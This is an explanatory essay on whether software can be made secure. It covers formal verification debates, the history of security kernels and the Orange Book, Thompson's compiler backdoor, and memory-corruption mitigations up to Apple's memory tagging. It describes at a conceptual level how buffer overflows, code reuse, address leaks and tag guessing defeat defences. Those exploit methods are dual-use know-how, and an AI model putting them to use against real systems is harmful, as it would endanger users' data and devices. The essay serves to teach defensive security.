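# Can software be made safe, or only safer? Security engineering and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery

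## What "safe" and "safer" mean for software

Software security deals with people who try to make a program do what its owner forbids, such as showing them someone else's messages or paying them someone else's money. Since the 1970s, security engineers have disagreed about how much defences can achieve. Some think a carefully built program can have no vulnerabilities for an attacker to find. Others think any program large enough to be useful contains vulnerabilities, and that defenders can only make them harder to find or more expensive to exploit. The two groups mean different things by "secure", which explains much of the disagreement.

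### One cropped photograph

In 2018 Google released version 9 of Android, its operating system for phones, with an editing tool, Markup, that let people crop pictures. In 2023 researchers discovered that Markup only marked the unwanted part of a picture as cropped and left its data in the file (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*). If a user cropped the number out of a photo of a bank card and posted the rest, anyone who received the picture and knew where to look could recover the number.

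Engineers call any mistake in a program a bug. Most bugs are only a nuisance. If Markup had saved pictures slightly too dark, for example, nobody would have lost a secret. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to forbid. The leftover data was a vulnerability because it gave strangers what the sender had tried to withhold. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, such as a small program that rebuilds the full picture from the file. Flaws with the same cause form a vulnerability class. Markup's flaw belongs to the class in which programs hide data they should delete, as when a document editor draws a black bar over a name but keeps the text underneath. According to Böhme, the largest class today comes from programs that misuse memory, for instance by reading past the end of a buffer, a stretch of memory reserved for a fixed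 amount of data.

A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a fix is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Anyone who noticed the leftover data before Google had a fix had a zero-day. Once the flaw is public and the patch is out, it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since publication. Attackers can still use it on any phone whose owner has not installed the update. Updating Markup also did not remove the hidden part from pictures people had already sent.

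Whether Markup had a flaw depends on what its makers required of it. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. Markup would meet a specification that the saved picture *display* only the area inside the frame, but not one that the saved file *contain* nothing from outside it. Michael (2026), in *When is a Verified Program Secure?*, defines a correct program as one that adheres to its specification, and a program can be correct in that sense and still leak a card number. *The Dark Side of the Code*, by Foley and Pieczul, records a joke that Bruce Christianson made when introducing their workshop talk: if nobody formally specifies a system, "it can never be insecure, it can only be surprising". Christianson credited the joke, from memory, to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

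Whether software is safe also depends on who is attacking. An attacker model, often called a threat model, is a description of what the attacker can see, do and spend. Someone who sees only a printout of the cropped picture learns nothing from Markup's mistake, but someone who has the file can read every byte of it. Someone who holds the unlocked phone can open the original photograph, so no cropping tool helps. Michael also asks what the owner wants to protect. A messaging app needs secrecy and unaltered messages, while an online shop may care more about staying available.

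### Three things "secure" can mean

In the strict sense, a program is safe against a class of attack when no attack of that class exists under stated assumptions, however long an attacker searches. People also call a program secure when they mean that no attack on it is worth the money and effort it would take, or that attacks on it are rarer than they used to be. Both of these mean the program is safer. Engineers support the two claims with different evidence, and the claims are affected differently when searching for attacks becomes easier.

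A claim that no attack exists means nothing without a specification and an attacker model. Nobody could prove or refute "Markup is secure", but someone could check a claim like "nobody who receives a file saved by Markup can recover the picture outside the frame, whatever they do with the bytes" against the code. The more precise claim also makes its assumptions clear, which are that the phone runs the code as written and that the sender posts the cropped copy, not the original.

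Writing the right specification is harder than it looks. Michael gives the example of a password check that accepts the right password and rejects every wrong one. It meets the obvious specification, but an attacker may still learn something about the real password from its response time. Cryptographers therefore also require such code to take the same time whatever the secret is, and researchers have proved that property for real cryptographic programs. But timing also depends on the processor. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early (speculative execution), and the resulting timing differences can reveal secrets. A specification of the program alone can't rule out these leaks, so the proof has to include assumptions about the machine. Michael concludes that a proof of security holds only under a particular attacker model and must change when the users'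 circumstances change.

Böhme identifies another gap, between the property people want and the version a tool can check. An attacker can violate the first without violating the second. Suppose Google had tested that the main image in each file contained nothing from outside the frame. Photo files often also hold a small preview image, and a file whose preview still showed the whole card would pass the test.

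Claims about cost need not be so precise, and markets provide evidence for them. Exploit brokers, firms that buy and resell zero-day exploits, publish what they will pay. Böhme cites a study of this market from 2016 to 2021 that tracked two brokers' prices for a full attack on an Android phone or iPhone, one that survives a restart. In that study, prices rose until 2019 and then held at 2.5 to 3 million dollars. A third broker later offered 20 million, which a senior Google security manager took as a sign that defences were working. That is a reasonable reading, but a high price can also mean that the buyer is rich and impatient. Software makers can produce similar evidence through bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. If a company offers a large sum for a certain kind of flaw and nobody claims it, finding one probably costs more than the offer. A new tool that makes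 searching cheaper can quickly invalidate that inference, even if the program has not changed.

Claims about how often attacks happen rest on counts, which are hard to interpret. In the same study, the number of zero-days that researchers saw in use against Windows, macOS, iOS and Android fell from 2016 to 2018, then rose until the end of the period. The count rose while brokers' listed prices were at or near their highest, so neither measure can replace the other. Counts also miss undetected attacks and rise when people look harder. Böhme (2025) points out in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* that a system with many published flaws may be much more secure than one with none, because people have examined it.

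### The arithmetic of searching

A small model shows why it matters so much which of these claims one is making. Suppose a program contains *n* flaws and an attacker finds each with probability *p*. The attacker misses any one flaw with probability 1 − *p*, misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Flaws in the program (*n*) | Chance of finding each (*p*) | Chance of finding at least one |
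|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 0 | any | 0% |

With a hundred flaws and *p* at 0.05, the attacker almost always gets in. Removing ninety of them takes enormous work and lowers the chance to 40%. If searching then becomes easier and *p* rises to 0.2, the chance climbs to 89%, although nobody has added a flaw. To get back to roughly 40%, the defenders would have to cut the remaining ten flaws to two. With no flaws, the chance is zero whatever the value of *p*.

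*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues that if a system has no ways to misbehave, it does not matter that the attacker is cleverer than the defender. But the same passage points out that an attacker searches for exactly the odd states that the builder failed to imagine, so testing under ordinary use is a poor guide to whether the system has any ways to misbehave.

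Here *n* can count the flaws of one class or all the flaws, and the two are easy to confuse. If seventy of the hundred flaws belong to one class and a better programming language makes that class impossible, the program becomes safe against that class. It is only safer against attackers in general, because thirty flaws remain and at *p* = 0.05 the attacker still finds at least one of them 79% of the time.

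The model makes three assumptions that are all false to some degree. The first is that finds are independent. An attacker whose method suits one flaw will often find related ones too, so successes cluster and the chance of finding at least one is lower than the formula gives. The second is that all flaws are equally hard to find. Defenders remove the easy ones first, so the ten that remain are probably harder than average and 40% is too pessimistic. The third is that one flaw is enough, whereas attacks on modern phones usually need several in a chain. If the attacker needs any two of the ten flaws, the chance at *p* = 0.05 is only 9%, which is the argument for layered defences, but at *p* = 0.2 it is 62%. Requiring a chain helps a great deal against a weak searcher, but this protection also weakens faster as searching improves.

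The formula also leaves out the defender's search. Suppose the maker looks for flaws independently, with the same skill as the attacker, and patches everything it finds before the attacker strikes. A flaw is then useful only if the attacker finds it and the maker misses it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). For ten flaws, the attacker's chance of success is 82% at *p* = 0.2, rises to 94% at *p* = 0.5, and falls to about 10% at *p* = 0.99. As both sides get better at searching, the attacker benefits first and the defender later. How long this period of higher risk lasts depends on how quickly patches reach people's machines. This version of the model unrealistically assumes they arrive instantly.

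### A fact of life, or somebody's mistake

The two old camps disagree about whether anyone can bring *n* to zero. One holds that software will always have vulnerabilities. Böhme argues that people must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system, for several reasons. Nobody can list in advance every property that a system needs. Analysts reason about a model of the software, while attackers work on the real system, including its faulty memory chips. Every check relies on other tools, which may have flaws of their own. Finally, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because a builder who writes one program together with its proof does not need a universal checker. Böhme also grants that such limits have not stopped progress in practice.

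The better support for this view is an asymmetry that Herley (2016) describes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. An attack can therefore refute the claim that a precaution is sufficient for security, but not the claim that it is *necessary*. Refuting that would take a secure system that lacks the precaution, and nobody can establish by observation that the system is secure. Böhme accordingly treats a security claim as a scientific conjecture that stands until someone finds a counterexample. The proper response to a successful attack is then to fix the program and find out why the existing tools missed the flaw, so that they catch the most general version of it next time. Böhme compares those tools to a fishing net, which is worth mending even though some fish will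 always slip through.

On the opposite view, every vulnerability comes from a line that somebody wrote or an assumption that somebody made, and could have been avoided. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra wanted programmers to stop saying "bug", which suggests an insect that crept in while nobody was watching, and to say "error", which "squarely puts the blame where it belongs". On this view, people who write and assume more carefully, with machines to check them, could produce software without vulnerabilities.

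Those who hold this view often point to jailbreaks, exploits that free a device from its maker's restrictions on what it may run. Around the turn of the century, hobbyists jailbroke practically every games console and phone that a manufacturer tried to lock, but nobody has published a complete jailbreak of an iPhone 14 or 15 running iOS 17 or 18. This trend is evidence that iPhones have become safer, but it doesn't show that they are safe, because companies sell ways into iPhones to governments, which have good reason to keep them secret. Böhme uses the same history to illustrate that attacks take increasing amounts of work. When two researchers presented a jailbreak in 2022, they told a listener who wanted to start jailbreaking that it was already too late, because a level of access that was once enough for a jailbreak now had to be followed by eight months of work.

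The two sides agree on much of the detail, despite their opposing slogans. Böhme accepts that a finished proof "inherently excludes large classes of security flaws" and ranks formally verified programs among the most secure systems. Careful advocates of flawless software accept that their proofs do not cover defective hardware or an employee who gives a password to a stranger. They still disagree about how much of the world's software it is practical to build that way, and about how many classes of flaw people can identify before an attacker demonstrates them.

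Böhme treats the requirement that Google's Markup violated, that cropping a photograph should remove the cropped part, as an unknown unknown, a property that people recognise as necessary only after someone exploits its absence. That seems generous to Google, because anyone asked about it in 2018 would surely have agreed that it was necessary. Either nobody wrote the requirement down or nobody checked it, and a written specification would probably have caught the flaw before release. Speculative execution is a much stronger example. Processor designers introduced it to make programs run faster, which it did, and researchers thinking like attackers later found that it also leaked secrets. It is hard to see what requirement anyone could have written at the time to catch that.

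## 1970 to 1990: secure kernels and the first doubts about proof

Until the 1960s most computers ran one person's job at a time, and an organisation could protect its secrets largely by controlling who entered the machine room. Time-sharing then let dozens of people use one computer at once from separate terminals, and only the operating system, the program that manages the machine, kept their work apart. The US Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified data together on such machines, although some users had no clearance to see the secrets. In 1972 one of its officers, Major Roger Schell, commissioned a panel to work out what that would take.

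### The case against "penetrate and patch"

The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), assumes that the attacker is a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write and run programs. Designers at the time had built systems to contain accidents, such as one user's faulty program overwriting another's data, and had dismissed the idea that a customer would attack on purpose.

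Owners who did worry hired a "tiger team" to break in, then repaired whatever the team had exploited. Schell called this "penetrate and patch". Anderson objected that such a test cannot show a system to be secure. If the team gets in, the owner can fix the flaws it found but doesn't know how many remain, and if the team fails, the owner learns only about the team. Every tiger team the panel knew of had succeeded. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), a history of military computer security, that Schell had seen people spend millions of dollars securing systems "to no real avail".

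Patching can therefore make a system safer but not safe, and it helps little when flaws are plentiful. In the earlier example of a hundred flaws, patching ten still leaves the attacker with a 99% chance of getting in. Meanwhile, the Air Force ran separate computers for separate levels of secrecy or cleared every user to the highest level, and the panel estimated that this wasted $100 million a year.

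### A checkpoint small enough to check

Anderson proposed putting every decision about access in one mechanism and getting that mechanism right. This mechanism, the reference monitor, checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Every access must go through it, and any program that bypasses it counts as part of it.

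GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so some accesses escaped the check. The operating system itself could be counted as the monitor, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several successful break-ins had also shown that people could tamper with it.

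Anderson called the software part of the monitor a security kernel. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions. Bugs in the rest of the operating system could remain, because they would no longer expose anyone's secrets. Anderson listed the assumptions behind this guarantee: the system identifies every user correctly, guards protect the building, nobody taps the lines, and the hardware works.

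The Air Force soon tested the idea's most promising starting point, Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT helped to create. Multics enforced access rules with hardware support and had a strong reputation for security. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), Paul Karger and Schell reported that they had broken into it through flaws in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They judged it much better designed than its rivals and safe enough for users who all held at least a Secret clearance, but they could not certify it as secure against malicious users. They still considered it a sound base for a kernel.

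*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned this experience into design principles. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping protection simple and small, because people have to inspect the code line by line to find unwanted access paths that ordinary use does not reveal. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access. "Least common mechanism" means minimising what all users share and depend on, since a flaw there hurts everyone. "Least privilege" gives each program only the rights its job needs, which limits the damage when one goes wrong.

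### What no procedure can decide

Even a perfect kernel will enforce bad access rules if its owner writes them. If Ann may let Bob read a file, and Bob may pass on what he receives, Ann would want to know who could end up reading it. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a procedure could answer such questions.

"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and a list of rights in each cell. The system's rules are commands that check for certain rights and, if they are present, add or remove rights, rows or columns. The "safety question" asks whether any sequence of commands, however long, can put a given right into a cell that lacked it. The question covers only the rules and assumes that the software carries them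 out correctly.

The proof that no procedure can always answer it goes as follows.

1. Take any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape as it moves from state to state.
2. Represent each cell of the tape by a row in the table, and the symbol in the cell by a right. Another right marks the machine's position and current state.
3. For each move the machine can make, write a command that changes the rights accordingly.
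4. The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state.
5. No procedure can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. So no procedure can answer the safety question for every set of rules and every starting table.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for at least one fixed set of rules, no procedure can give the correct answer for every starting table.

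Rice's theorem, one of Böhme's reasons for expecting flaws in any large system, shows that a similar limit applies to programs in general. Suppose a procedure could always determine correctly whether any given program will ever print the password file. Take any program *M* and any input, and write a new program that runs *M* on that input with its output switched off and then prints the password file. The new program prints the file if and only if *M* finishes. The procedure could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do. The same argument works for every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none do.

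These results show that no single procedure can judge every system correctly. A builder can still prove a particular system safe, and a machine can check the finished proof step by step. A procedure can also reject every program it cannot settle, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Designers can also restrict what people may write. Harrison and colleagues compared their result to one about programming languages. No procedure can determine, for every grammar, whether it is ambiguous, but designers routinely use a restricted kind of grammar that a simple test shows to be unambiguous.

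Restricting a permission system can also make its safety decidable, though it can make the system much less useful. Harrison and colleagues found a procedure that decides safety when each command makes only one change, but they admitted that such systems were unrealistic because a command could not both create a file and record its owner. Their proof had a gap, which Tripunitara and Li repaired in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, and the main undecidability result stands. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, published by O'Reilly, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size. A real computer has limited memory, so a procedure could in principle try every possible table, but the search would probably take exponential time even without commands that create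 new rows or columns.

### A definition of "secure", and the first attempts at proof

The Air Force needed fixed rules that a kernel could enforce, and David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied them between 1972 and 1976. Under these rules, nobody may read data above their clearance. A program that has read secret data may not write to a less secret file, because it might be a Trojan horse, a useful program that secretly copies what it reads. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if every change follows the rules. An evaluator could therefore check each kind of change once, without checking every possible sequence of changes.

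In practice, some programs had to break the rules. A program that prints everyone's documents has to read top-secret files and also send unclassified ones to the printer, which violates the rule against writing down. Designers had to exempt such programs and check that each one could be trusted, so the trusted computing base grew well beyond the kernel. Programs could also leak data through channels that the rules did not cover. If a system blocks changes to a file while someone reads it, a Trojan horse can signal a secret one bit at a time by opening and closing an unclassified file. Designers could slow such leaks but not remove them. In 1985 John McLean described a system that answers any request by downgrading everything to the lowest level of secrecy, and argued that it satisfied Bell and LaPadula's theorem. Whether this refutes their model is disputed, but it illustrates how a proof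 can succeed when the definition of security is wrong.

Proving that real code followed the rules went slowly. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe three projects of the 1970s. SRI, a research institute, wrote a 400-page formal specification for its Provably Secure Operating System, and after seven years the researchers suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40% of a kernel but never finished. Autodin II, a military network built around a kernel, received its security certification two and a half years late, and the government cancelled it in 1982.

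### Would anyone believe a proof about a program?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail. Published proofs in mathematics are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Mathematicians catch such errors, and come to believe theorems, because they read interesting proofs, explain them to colleagues and use them in other work. The paper argued that nobody would read a program's verification, which is thousands of lines of dull, shallow steps, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all.

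They also objected that no proof covers the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification. Real specifications are enormous, and they gave the example of the French railways' payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. They saw no reason why a proof should survive a change to even one line of a program, and programs change all the time. If anybody ever built an automatic verifier, they predicted, its output for a real program would always be "not verified".

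The journal printed the replies in November. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, were delighted, and Pomerantz said he now knew why he need not look for proofs of his company's programs. Two other letters defended proof. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared an unproved program to a mathematician's conjecture, and testing it on a few cases to checking a theorem of geometry by drawing diagrams. W. D. Maurer answered the objections one by one. He argued that people trust compilers although nobody reads the machine code they produce, and that if programmers prove each subroutine separately, a change to one leaves the proofs of the others intact. He also accused the critics of reviving an old fallacy, that it is futile to try to prove any program correct because nobody can prove every correct program correct. He agreed with them about specifications,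 and said that in his experience mistakes in the specification were usually more common than failures to meet it.

De Millo and his co-authors responded that Maurer and Lamport were confusing elegant algorithms with real programs, which are mostly boring. They also pointed out that no objective evidence showed that proof raised confidence more than ordinary testing did. That was a fair challenge in 1979. Maurer himself put the cost of proving a two-page cheque-writing program at about $10,000 and admitted that this made no commercial sense.

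Their central argument has still aged badly. Nobody has to read a long proof if a machine checks each step, provided that people can trust the checker. Another correspondent, Harvey Abramson, asked who would verify the verifier, and a good answer is Anderson's advice to keep the part that must be right small enough to examine. The prediction about "not verified" failed in 2009, when researchers finished a machine-checked proof of a complete kernel, seL4. The objections about specifications and the work each change requires have held up much better. De Millo and his co-authors also wanted programmers to judge software as engineers judge bridges, by reliability rather than perfection. That makes sense for payroll software but fits security poorly because, unlike a bridge, a secure system has attackers searching for the one unusual input that would make it fail.

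In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport wrote that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made excellent observations but drawn wrong conclusions. He objected that they had presented the debate as a choice between engineering with no verification and the most naive version of verification.

### The back door that leaves no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, raised a different doubt in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that the computer runs. Thompson described a compiler that recognises the password-checking program and adds a back door when translating it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the compiler also recognises its own source and inserts the code for both steps whenever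 it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete that code from the source. Every later compiler built with the corrupted one inherits it, and no review of source code will reveal it.

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics. Anderson had already warned in 1972 that developers of a secure system must either certify their compilers free of trap doors or check the compilers' output independently. Thompson made the danger vivid and concluded that you cannot trust code you did not entirely create yourself.

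Ken Thompson's argument about compiler back doors shows that a proof about source code leaves the compiler in the trusted computing base, along with whatever compiled the compiler and the hardware beneath. A patient examiner can still find such a back door in the machine code. David A. Wheeler published a less laborious test in 2005. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. Under suitable conditions, any difference is a warning, and an exact match rules out the back door unless the second compiler hides a matching one. The tester still has to trust something, but an attacker would have to corrupt two independent tools in the same way.

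### The Orange Book's top grade

The Air Force cut off funding for kernel work in 1976. Schell (1979) protested in a military journal with an imaginary foreign spy's report that America had developed security kernels but had recently stopped work on them. The Department of Defense took up the cause, and in the early 1980s it set up an evaluation centre within the National Security Agency. In 1983 the centre drafted the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading commercial systems from D, for minimal protection, through C and B to A1.

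A1 required a formal proof, produced with approved software, that the system's specification obeyed a security model, but not a proof that the code obeyed the specification. The centre expected to add a grade A2 for that but never did, because verifying code took too much labour. Highly trained specialists could verify perhaps two to six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 15 to 45 years to verify 20,000 lines of trusted code.

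Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built one of the leading theorem provers, called proving only the design a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a proved design is worthless until someone shows that the running program follows it. Peter Neumann of SRI thought the approach was sensible. He argued that a real system changes before anybody can finish proving its code, and that the biggest gains come from finding mistakes in the design. Both sides had a point, but only Boyer and Moore were talking about a guarantee. An A1 certificate was good evidence that a system was safer, and it ruled out some design flaws, but a single mistake in the code could still let an attacker in.

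According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the first system to earn the A1 grade was Honeywell's secure communications computer, SCOMP, in 1985. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted programs outside the kernel had as many again. The proof tools were slow and could not handle the whole specification, so the developers did much of the proof by tedious hand analysis. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it moved the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the next grade down, so Honeywell dropped the formal work.

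Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Defense Data Network, took from 1984 to 1991 to complete, including five years of evaluation. Its developer had learned from Autodin II, where programmers and proof specialists worked apart and the specialists ended up deriving their specification from the finished code. This time the programmers took classes in the formal notation, and the specialists read the code and found problems early. This was the kind of social process that De Millo and his co-authors had said program proofs could never have. Boeing and Gemini Computers also won A1 ratings for network products, but very few products earned the rating.

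The VAX security kernel never received an A1 rating. Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, conceived the project in 1981 to let several operating systems share a single VAX computer securely. The developers kept their development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company network, so that nobody could plant a back door. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with 1,000 instructions in the early demonstration. The team never completed the formal specification, but its members were confident that the kernel would earn an A1 rating, and outside users tested it successfully from late 1989.

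Digital then cancelled it. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible and a former member of Anderson's panel, explained that too few customers would have bought it. Export controls would have hampered sales even to close NATO allies. The VAX models it ran on were by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential customers criticised the omission. Above all, Digital was about to sell a secure time-sharing system to customers who had largely moved to individual workstations. The company had plans to fix these problems, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever repay the cost.

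## 1988 to 2025: defences that raise the cost of an attack

While Digital was building its VAX kernel, most computers ran software that nobody had proved anything about. Much of it was written in C, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and overloaded thousands of machines. One way it got in was through a Unix service that told remote users who was using a computer. The service set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked whether the request would fit.

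Software makers have fixed many flaws of this kind since then, but they keep finding more. So they have also built mitigations, defences that leave a flaw in place but make it harder to exploit.

### How a long message takes over a program

When one function, or part of a program, hands work to another, the computer stores the memory address where it should resume afterwards. This return address sits near the second function's data, often just past a buffer. C does not check that data fit the buffer. If a function copies a 600-byte message into a 512-byte buffer, the last 88 bytes overwrite whatever comes next, which may include the return address. The sender can then choose where the computer goes when the function finishes. In the classic attack, the new address pointed back into the message, which contained instructions, and the computer ran them with all the program's rights.

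*SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, traces them all to a pointer, or stored memory address, that leads somewhere it should not. Some pointers run past the end of their buffer, and others are out of date because the program has given back the memory but kept its address. If the program uses an old address after the system has put something else there, and an attacker controls the new contents, the program may treat the attacker's data as its own.

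Instead of taking control, an attacker might use such a flaw to change a stored value that records whether the user is an administrator, or to read memory that the program should have kept private. Reading memory turned out to matter a great deal, because many defences depend on secrets.

Checking every memory access would stop all these attacks. Szekeres and colleagues describe SoftBound, a tool that provably catches every access outside a buffer if it covers the whole program, but it slowed programs by 67% on average. In their comparison, defences that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely came into wide use. Rewriting billions of lines of C in memory-safe languages looked equally unrealistic in 2013. The defences that spread had little effect on speed, and each blocked one step of an attack.

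### Five defences and how attackers adapted

A stack canary is a random number that the program places between a function's buffers and its return address. Before the function returns, the program checks the number and stops if it has changed. A continuous overflow has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address. The defence works only if attackers write in one continuous run and cannot learn the number. Some flaws let them skip the canary by writing directly to a chosen place, and others let them change stored addresses that no canary protects.

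Canaries also protect only the functions that have them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a 17-year-old overflow in the FreeBSD operating system. The vulnerable function had no canary because the compiler added them only to functions with buffers of text characters, and this buffer held integers.

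Non-executable memory prevents the processor from running instructions in an attacker's message by making each region of memory either writable or executable, never both. This completely blocks the classic attack, in which attackers supply their own code, but they can instead string together fragments of the instructions already in a large program. Szekeres and colleagues note that the standard C library alone usually supplies enough fragments for any computation. Browsers also cannot follow the rule strictly, because they translate the scripts on web pages into machine code as they run.

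An attacker who reuses existing code has to know where it is. Address space layout randomisation puts the pieces of a program in different places each time it starts, so the addresses an attacker prepared are wrong. It works only if attackers can neither learn the layout nor guess often enough to hit it. Older 32-bit machines had so few possible positions that an attacker could try them all. In 2013 most versions of Linux left the main program at a fixed address, because moving it would have slowed it by about 10%.

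The main way round randomisation was to make the program reveal a memory address. A script in a web page could then use that address to finish building the attack on the victim's machine. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, most against browsers and their add-ons, that defeated both randomisation and non-executable memory by leaking an address and reusing existing code.

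With control-flow integrity, a program checks that its source code allows a jump to a stored address before making it. Since 2018, Apple has used a related method in which the iPhone's processor cryptographically signs stored addresses and rejects altered ones. Neither method stops an attacker who changes only the administrator setting, because that doesn't divert the program and every jump remains legitimate. In Apple's first version, timing differences from speculative execution could also reveal a valid signature.

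Sandboxing assumes that attackers will compromise some part of a program, so it runs the risky part with few rights. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this principle of "least privilege" in 1975. Firefox runs each website in a separate sandboxed process, according to *The zero-days are numbered*, which its maker, Mozilla, published in April 2026. An attacker who takes over a page then needs another flaw to escape the sandbox.

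A sandbox relies on whatever surrounds it having no flaw the attacker can reach. Anderson made the same assumption about his security kernel, but that kernel was small enough to check, whereas the operating system around a browser has millions of lines of code. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of attacks seen in 2025, found that that year's browser escapes went through the operating system or device-specific parts such as graphics software, and that none broke the sandbox's general design.

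Engineers call combining such layers defence in depth. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, suppose another layer means an attacker needs any three flaws instead of two. If the chance of finding each flaw is 0.05, the attacker's chance of success drops from 9% to 1%. At 0.2 it drops from 62% to 32%, but at 0.5 it is still 95%. Real layers differ, and a flaw in one doesn't help an attacker get past another, so these figures probably overstate the attacker's chances.

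Mitigations also help when no one is attacking, because they turn hidden flaws into visible crashes. OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, switched several of them on permanently, so programmers whose software crashed had to fix it.

### Guessing a four-bit tag

Memory tagging, which the chip designer Arm specified in 2019, comes closer to checking every access. The system gives each block of memory a tag, and a pointer to that block carries the same tag. Whenever the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two and can stop the program if they differ. Arm's tags are four bits long, so only 16 different tags are possible.

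Suppose a flaw lets an attacker send a pointer to a block whose tag is random. The tags match by luck 1 time in 16, or about 6%. If the tags are fresh at every attempt, the attacker fails *k* times in a row with probability (15/16)^*k*, and so gets through at least once with probability

1 − (15/16)^*k*.

| Attempts (*k*) | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 11 | 51% |
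| 36 | 90% |
| 72 | 99% |

How much protection that gives depends on the attacker. A spy who wants to read one journalist's messages would probably crash the journalist's phone several times first, and each crash may leave a record that reveals the exploit. A criminal who does not care whose phone it is can try once on each of a thousand phones and get into about 60. An exploit that needs two independent guesses works only 1 time in 256, so the attacker needs about 177 attempts for an even chance of success. But an attacker who can learn the tag doesn't have to guess, and researchers have shown that speculative execution can reveal tags on Google's Pixel phones.

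Apple announced its own version of memory tagging, *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (MIE), with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. According to Apple, the memory allocator always gives neighbouring blocks different tags, so an overflow into the next block fails every time, not just 15 times in 16 as with plain tagging. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, which catches out-of-date pointers, and it puts different types of data in separate regions, which makes it harder to pass one type off as another. Tagging is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, and each access is checked immediately. Arm's original design also allowed a mode that reports bad accesses late, which gives an attacker a moment to act.

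Much of the remaining work went into keeping the tags secret. The system often reseeds the random number generator that picks them, and Apple designed the processor so that tag values have no effect on speculative execution. Apple also limited what attackers can learn from an older kind of leak through speculative execution. It estimates that they would typically need 25 or more pieces of code with this leak for a reliable attack, unless one of them is related to the flaw they are exploiting.

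Apple's in-house attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploits that spyware companies had used against iPhones so that they would work on phones with MIE. It failed, even after swapping in new flaws. This is good evidence that MIE breaks the attacks known at the time. It is weaker evidence about attacks designed with MIE in mind, although Apple also examined the recent flaws it thought most likely to survive.

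An overflow that stays inside one block still succeeds, because the whole block has the same tag. Apple calls such flaws extremely rare. MIE also doesn't protect against flaws that don't involve misusing memory, such as the one that let people recover the cropped parts of photographs edited in Markup. Older phones lack the hardware for it. Apple writes that "there's no such thing as perfect security" and says it aims to make spyware "immensely more expensive" to develop.

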